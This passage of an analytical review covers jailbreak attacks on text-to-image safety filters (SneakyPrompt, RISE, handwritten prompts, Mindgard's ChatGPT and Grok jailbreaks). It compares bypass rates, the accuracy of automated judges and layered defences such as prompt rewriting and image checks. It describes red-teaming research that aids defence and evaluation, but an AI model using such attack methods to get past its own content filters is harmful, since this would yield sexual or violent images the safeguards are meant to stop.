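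SAGE did less well on a newer model, Stable Diffusion 2.1. The attack success rate fell from 21.8% to 5.7% on the SneakyPrompt prompts, but was still 30.8% on the prompts of another attack.

Results from different studies can't be compared directly, even when the prompt sets and detectors have the same names. For ESD, an early erasure method, Qi and colleagues report a success rate of 38.5% on SneakyPrompt's prompts, while Zhang and colleagues report 0.6%. Both studies used NudeNet to check images from versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Qi and colleagues generated three images per prompt, which may explain part of the gap. The detector's settings or the choice of prompts may explain the rest.

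Yousaf and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack, with 310 prompts and two images for each. Three automated judges put its success rate at 84.5% to 95.5% on the unaltered model and at most 2.3% on SAGE. It is unclear whether they rebuilt the prompts for SAGE. Even if they did, the attack searches for wording with the same embedding as a forbidden phrase, and SAGE has already trained the encoder to treat that phrase as harmless. An attack guided by the generated images, as SneakyPrompt is, would be a harder test.

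### Fresh attacks on filters and altered models

*Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with SneakyPrompt, reran SneakyPrompt against three filters and two altered models, MACE and SafeGen. It also introduced an attack that writes fluent prompts, and tested it both alone and as a starting point for SneakyPrompt. The ranges below cover three sets of 100 pornographic target prompts. Rows for the filters give the bypass rate. The altered models never refuse, so their rows give the CLIP similarity between the image and the target prompt.

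| Defence | No attack | New attack, no access to the target | SneakyPrompt | Both attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 9–46% | 70–91% | 100% | 100% |
| Text classifier | 10–15% | 23–29% | 46–88% | 96–98% |
| CLIP image classifier | 18–53% | 59–75% | 97–100% | 99–100% |
| MACE | 0.214–0.258 | 0.204–0.247 | 0.268–0.277 | 0.275–0.285 |
| SafeGen | 0.224–0.251 | 0.236–0.260 | 0.275–0.285 | 0.293–0.295 |

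The text classifier was the only filter that substantially hindered SneakyPrompt, in 2023 and again here, but a better starting point removed nearly all of that protection. The average number of queries also fell, from 5.6–10.5 to 2.3–3.6. A provider could not have foreseen this from the classifier's low figure of 6.67% in the SafeGuider study.

Yang and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that their search would also work against altered models. The rows for MACE and SafeGen only partly confirm this. The images were closer to the forbidden request after SneakyPrompt's search than without an attack, but closeness was measured by CLIP similarity, which the search itself tries to increase, and an image can score well with the forbidden part missing. The table doesn't show how many of the images a judge would have counted as violations.

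An attacker with no access to the target did much worse against altered models. On MACE, the new attack's images were less similar to the request than those from the original prompts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that alignment is the stronger defence against such attackers. Providers therefore have reason to watch for repeated queries, since the feedback from them strengthens an otherwise weak attack on an altered model. Jiang and colleagues also suggest using their attack during alignment so that the model learns to handle adversarial prompts. Yang and colleagues had made a similar proposal for filters.

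### Odd wording as a warning sign

Attacks that swap words or insert symbols often leave strange sentences, which can help a defender detect them. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, at most 5% of the prompts from two older attacks passed the text classifier, compared with 10–15% of the unaltered requests, because the attacks had turned readable sentences into gibberish. Qi and colleagues found the same pattern in embeddings. On a measure of distance between two sets of prompts, where 0 means they match, prompts with inserted symbols scored 0.993 against harmless captions. Prompts that used euphemisms and other substitute words scored 0.496, so they were much harder to tell from ordinary requests.

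SneakyPrompt falls somewhere between natural and incoherent language. Qi and colleagues class it with the attacks that keep language natural, while Jiang and colleagues say its prompts lack coherence. Both descriptions fit the cat sentence, where "glucose" is an ordinary English word in a grammatical place but isn't something a person can pet. A vocabulary filter won't catch this, and the one for non-English words barely slowed the attack, so a detector would have to check whether the sentence makes sense.

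Fluent attacks lack the strange wording that might give them away. After Jiang and colleagues trained their attack with feedback from the defended model, 70–83% of its prompts passed the text classifier at the first attempt. Harmless prompts can also look strange, because people misspell things, use names and foreign words, and deliberately ask image generators for scenes that make no sense. Strange wording is a reasonable ground for checking the image more closely, but blocking on it alone would stop many harmless requests and miss the more capable attackers.

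## Whether the attack works on current image generators

OpenAI did not respond when Yang and colleagues reported SneakyPrompt, so it isn't clear whether the company fixed DALL·E 2. The question soon mattered less, because OpenAI released DALL·E 3 the same year with more safety checks.

SneakyPrompt produced no forbidden images when it was rerun against DALL·E 3, which is the most direct evidence on newer systems. The same study did not run SneakyPrompt against the generators of 2026, so the evidence that it would fail against them is indirect. Other attacks still succeed, some without a search program.

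### Several checks in a row

The 2023 experiments on Stable Diffusion tested each filter separately. Commercial services now combine a prompt check, an image check and a model trained to avoid forbidden content.

DALL·E 3 screened both prompts and generated images. According to The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3*, ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts with the help of blocklists and a text moderation tool. OpenAI also trained a classifier to stop "racy" images after generation, and its *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists separate tests of how well the classifier recognised them.

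OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, measures the safety layers separately. Classifiers first check the request and can refuse it. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policies, then checks all inputs to the image generator, as well as the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the system with prompts written to produce forbidden images. An automated judge used the consensus of ten judgements per image to decide which images broke the rules.

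| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Violations caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Violations caught by at least one check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed violations as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

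In thinking mode, the system reasons about the request before drawing, and OpenAI trained it to turn a forbidden request into a safe picture. It therefore produces far fewer violations, but the checks catch a smaller share of them, so the final violation rate is nearly the same in both modes.

Two checks catch more violations than one because they often miss different images. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 violations, and the prompt check caught 60 of those. If the checks failed independently, both would have missed about 20 violations. The actual number was 27, so some images are hard for both. SneakyPrompt has to get past both checks with a single prompt, and swapping words helps mainly with the prompt check.

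OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) compares two new image models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0. A language model now takes over the first check. Users would have seen a forbidden image for 1.09% of the adversarial prompts with Sunburst, 1.41% with Flare and 1.64% with Images 2.0, again according to an automated judge. None of these differences is statistically significant. For sexual content, the rates were 0.52% for Sunburst, 1.04% for Flare and 2.07% for Images 2.0, which fit one, two and four images out of 193 prompts.

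OpenAI ran these tests itself on a fixed set of prompts. Nobody rewrote a prompt after the system refused it, so the tests are closer to a replay than to an adaptive attack. But a real attacker might not get to rewrite a prompt many times. In a passage about biological risks, OpenAI says it suspends some accounts with ongoing patterns of misuse. If it does the same for sexual and violent images, a search that needs about two dozen queries per prompt becomes riskier for the attacker.

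### The rerun on DALL·E 3

Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle, an AI security company, reran SneakyPrompt for their September 2026 RISE study, using the original code and the original set of about 200 target prompts. On a local model, they report a 100% attack success rate, which matches the published result. On DALL·E 3, the rate was 0% according to both the nudity detector NudeNet and human review.

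The result on the local model matches the original paper less closely than it appears to. The local model was SLD-Strong, a version of Stable Diffusion that steers away from unsafe content while it generates the image, and Yang and colleagues did not report a test on it. Their 100% figures are bypass rates for separate filters on ordinary Stable Diffusion, not counts of violations. They also did not use NudeNet as their judge, contrary to the RISE study's description. The local run does show that White Circle had the code working and could beat a weak defence with it.

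The zero successes in 200 attempts are more informative, because they make a true success rate above about 1.5% unlikely. The 57.15% from DALL·E 2 is a bypass rate, so some of the drop may come from stricter counting, and the difference can't be read as a 57-point improvement in filters.

Another reason for caution is that Kharlapenko and colleagues describe their reruns as best effort. They give no query limit or bypass rate for SneakyPrompt on DALL·E 3, so we can't tell whether the filters blocked everything or let through harmless pictures. They were also comparing older attacks with a new one of their own, and a security company has some interest in finding that existing tests are inadequate. SneakyPrompt was not singled out, though, since two other published attacks that reached 96% and 92% on local models in the same study also scored 0% on DALL·E 3 under human review.

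Even if the result of zero is exactly right, it doesn't show which defence stopped the attack. DALL·E 3 differs from DALL·E 2 in the image model, the rewriting of prompts and the checks on text and images. Rewriting alone might stop the attack, because SneakyPrompt needs its odd words to reach the image model unchanged. A language model rewriting "the adorable little glucose" could easily turn it into something about sugar. The RISE study didn't test the effect of rewriting separately.

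A separate experiment tested the strictness of a filter with other attacks. It used a local copy of FLUX.2, a recent image generator, with OpenAI's moderation tool, and changed only the score at which the tool blocks sexual content. At a permissive threshold of 0.85, two attacks that learn from feedback produced violations in 13.0% and 8.3% of images, as judged by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. At a strict threshold of 0.05, the same trained attacks produced no violations.

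Training at the strict threshold didn't help either, because there were almost no successful examples to learn from. While collecting training examples for one attack, Kharlapenko and colleagues got 51 violating images from 1,444 attempts at the permissive setting and 3 from 1,550 at the strict one. SneakyPrompt would probably have the same problem, since it learns little from a refusal. A threshold of 0.05 would presumably also refuse many harmless requests, which the attack results don't measure.

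### How far to trust the judge

The RISE study's more general complaint is about measurement. Its authors collected human labels for about 1,300 generated images, sorting them into weak or no violation, borderline, and explicit violation. Only the last group counted. They then checked how well automated judges agreed, using two standard measures:

precision = confirmed violations the judge flags / all images the judge flags

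recall = confirmed violations the judge flags / all confirmed violations

The researchers measured precision and recall for nudity on four commercial systems. A judge with low precision raises false alarms, and one with low recall misses real violations. InternVL2 is an openly available model that interprets images. Gemini 2.5 Flash used detailed criteria that the researchers had written and revised in trial runs.

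| System that made the images | NudeNet | InternVL2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 67% / 8% | 35% / 79% | 67% / 70% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 60% / 12% | 19% / 88% | 51% / 73% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 17% / 5% | 29% / 95% | 56% / 91% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 71% / 24% | 33% / 95% | 68% / 71% |

NudeNet found between 5% and 24% of the confirmed violations, which works out to 13 of 122 across the four systems. InternVL2 found most of the violations, but at least 65% of the images it flagged were not explicit violations. Gemini was the best of the three but still raised a false alarm about a third of the time or more. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore base their main claims on human review.

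A published attack success rate can therefore be wrong in either direction. If precision and recall are known for the same kind of images, the correction is

confirmed rate = reported rate × precision / recall

In the DALL·E 3 row, a reported rate of 30% with InternVL2 as judge would fall to about 13%, while a reported 1% with NudeNet would rise to more than 8%. These figures are only illustrations, because both measures change with the mix of images.

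Measured success rates shift especially when an attack trains against the judge, because it learns to produce images that the judge misclassifies. One attack, RPG-RT, had a published success rate of 31.33% on DALL·E 3. In White Circle's rerun, with 30 images for each of 33 prompts, NudeNet counted 17 prompts (52%) as successes. Gemini flagged only 3 of the 990 images as violating. Those images came from at most 3 prompts, so the success rate per prompt was at most 9% under Gemini. The study compares 52% with 0.3%, which exaggerates the drop because the first figure counts prompts and the second counts images.

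This correction can't fix SneakyPrompt's published bypass rates, but it is relevant to the research defences scored with NudeNet. A defence could look nearly perfect if the violations it let through were mostly of the kind NudeNet misses. The problem is probably smaller for these defences than the table suggests, because images that get past strict filters tend to be the ones that are hard for classifiers to detect, and most of the defence studies used older Stable Diffusion models without such a filter. On Leonardo.ai, a commercial service with much weaker protection, NudeNet found 55% of the confirmed violations with 88% precision.

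The human labels have weaknesses too. The annotators came from the author team and worked without detailed rubrics. Their agreement on nudity was only 0.46 to 0.57 by Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The main nudity sample also included extra images that Gemini had scored highly. This probably inflates Gemini's measured recall, because violations it missed were less likely to be sampled.

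### What a newer attack achieves

White Circle's own attack is also called RISE. It has a search stage and a second stage that reuses the best results of the search. The second stage sent each system up to 1,500 requests, three per prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if at least one of its three images was a nudity violation.

| System | Success rate per prompt, Gemini as judge | Success rate per prompt, confirmed by people |
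|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.44% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.80% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.06% | 3.27% |

Since one rule-breaking image in three is enough to count as a success, the share of individual images that broke the rules could be as low as a third of these rates. In the search stage, the human-confirmed rates were 5.16%, 5.72% and 1.52%. Leonardo.ai reached 40.1% in that stage.

DALL·E 3 was the least resistant of the three systems to this attack, even though SneakyPrompt had a 0% success rate against it. That result was due as much to the limits of the older method as to DALL·E 3's defenses. An attacker with a better search method and a few thousand requests can still get forbidden images from all three systems, though most attempts fail.

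Nudity is among the better-protected categories. Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested four others, but could not review every flagged image by hand. For most of these results, they multiplied the success rate measured with Gemini by Gemini's precision on a labelled sample. On GPT-Image-2, the attack succeeded on an estimated 19.1% of prompts for graphic violence, 31.0% for hateful content, 11.2% for self-injury and 7.4% for suicide. On Nano Banana 2, the rate for self-injury was 47.0%. I would treat these percentages as approximate, because people agree less about what counts as a violation in these four categories (kappa was 0.24 to 0.38 on the DALL·E 3 images). For example, a red liquid may or may not be blood.

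OpenAI's own test of Images 2.0, which appears to be the same model inside ChatGPT, found forbidden image rates of 1.93% for violence and 0.36% for hate. Three tries per prompt can explain at most a threefold difference. The rest must come from different definitions, differences between ChatGPT and the API, and RISE's search for weak spots, where OpenAI used fixed prompts. The two studies' rates for sexual content are much closer, at 3.27% and 2.07%.

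### Ordinary wording

Handwritten prompts still work, although SneakyPrompt was meant to save attackers the work of writing them. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested prompts in everyday language on Google's Gemini, Qwen 2, Sora and Stable Diffusion 1.4. These prompts need no search program or access to the model, and the researchers report attack success rates of up to 74.47%.

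That number is the maximum across models and types of prompt. It is the percentage of prompts that succeeded, and a prompt counts as a success if at least one of its several images is violating. A comparison with automated attacks used four images per prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same lightly protected model that Yang and colleagues attacked. The best type of handwritten prompt averaged 71.50%, and the strongest automated attack averaged 86.56%. Three automated classifiers were used to label the images, including Q16, whose precision on nudity ranged from 16% to 80% in the RISE study. The result is good evidence that an attacker needs little skill against an old model, but much weaker evidence about how often the same wording works on a current service.

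In June 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security startup, showed that a simple prompt could make the latest public version of ChatGPT produce sexualised and graphically violent images, according to a BBC story that Capital FM republished as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. They had told OpenAI in May and at first received an automated message, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S\*\* Crime Scene' Images*. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they got around the block with minor changes.

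After the BBC contacted it, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that Mindgard replied that small changes could still mislead the system. Blocking a known prompt is the easiest fix and the easiest to get around, for the same reason that a word list was the easiest filter for SneakyPrompt to bypass.

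In July, Mindgard found that the jailbreak also worked on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that the prompt never explicitly asked for sexual or violent content. Grok's images looked more stylised than ChatGPT's. When Axios tried the prompt itself, Grok refused every time, but Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed. SpaceXAI did not respond to Axios. Grok's terms of service warn that some inputs may lead to sexual or violent output.

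Both accounts can be true, since the same prompt doesn't always produce the same result. Mindgard's reports show that ordinary wording got forbidden images out of two major services in the summer of 2026. But the reports, at least as the press describes them, don't include the number of failed attempts, so it's unclear how many tries this took.
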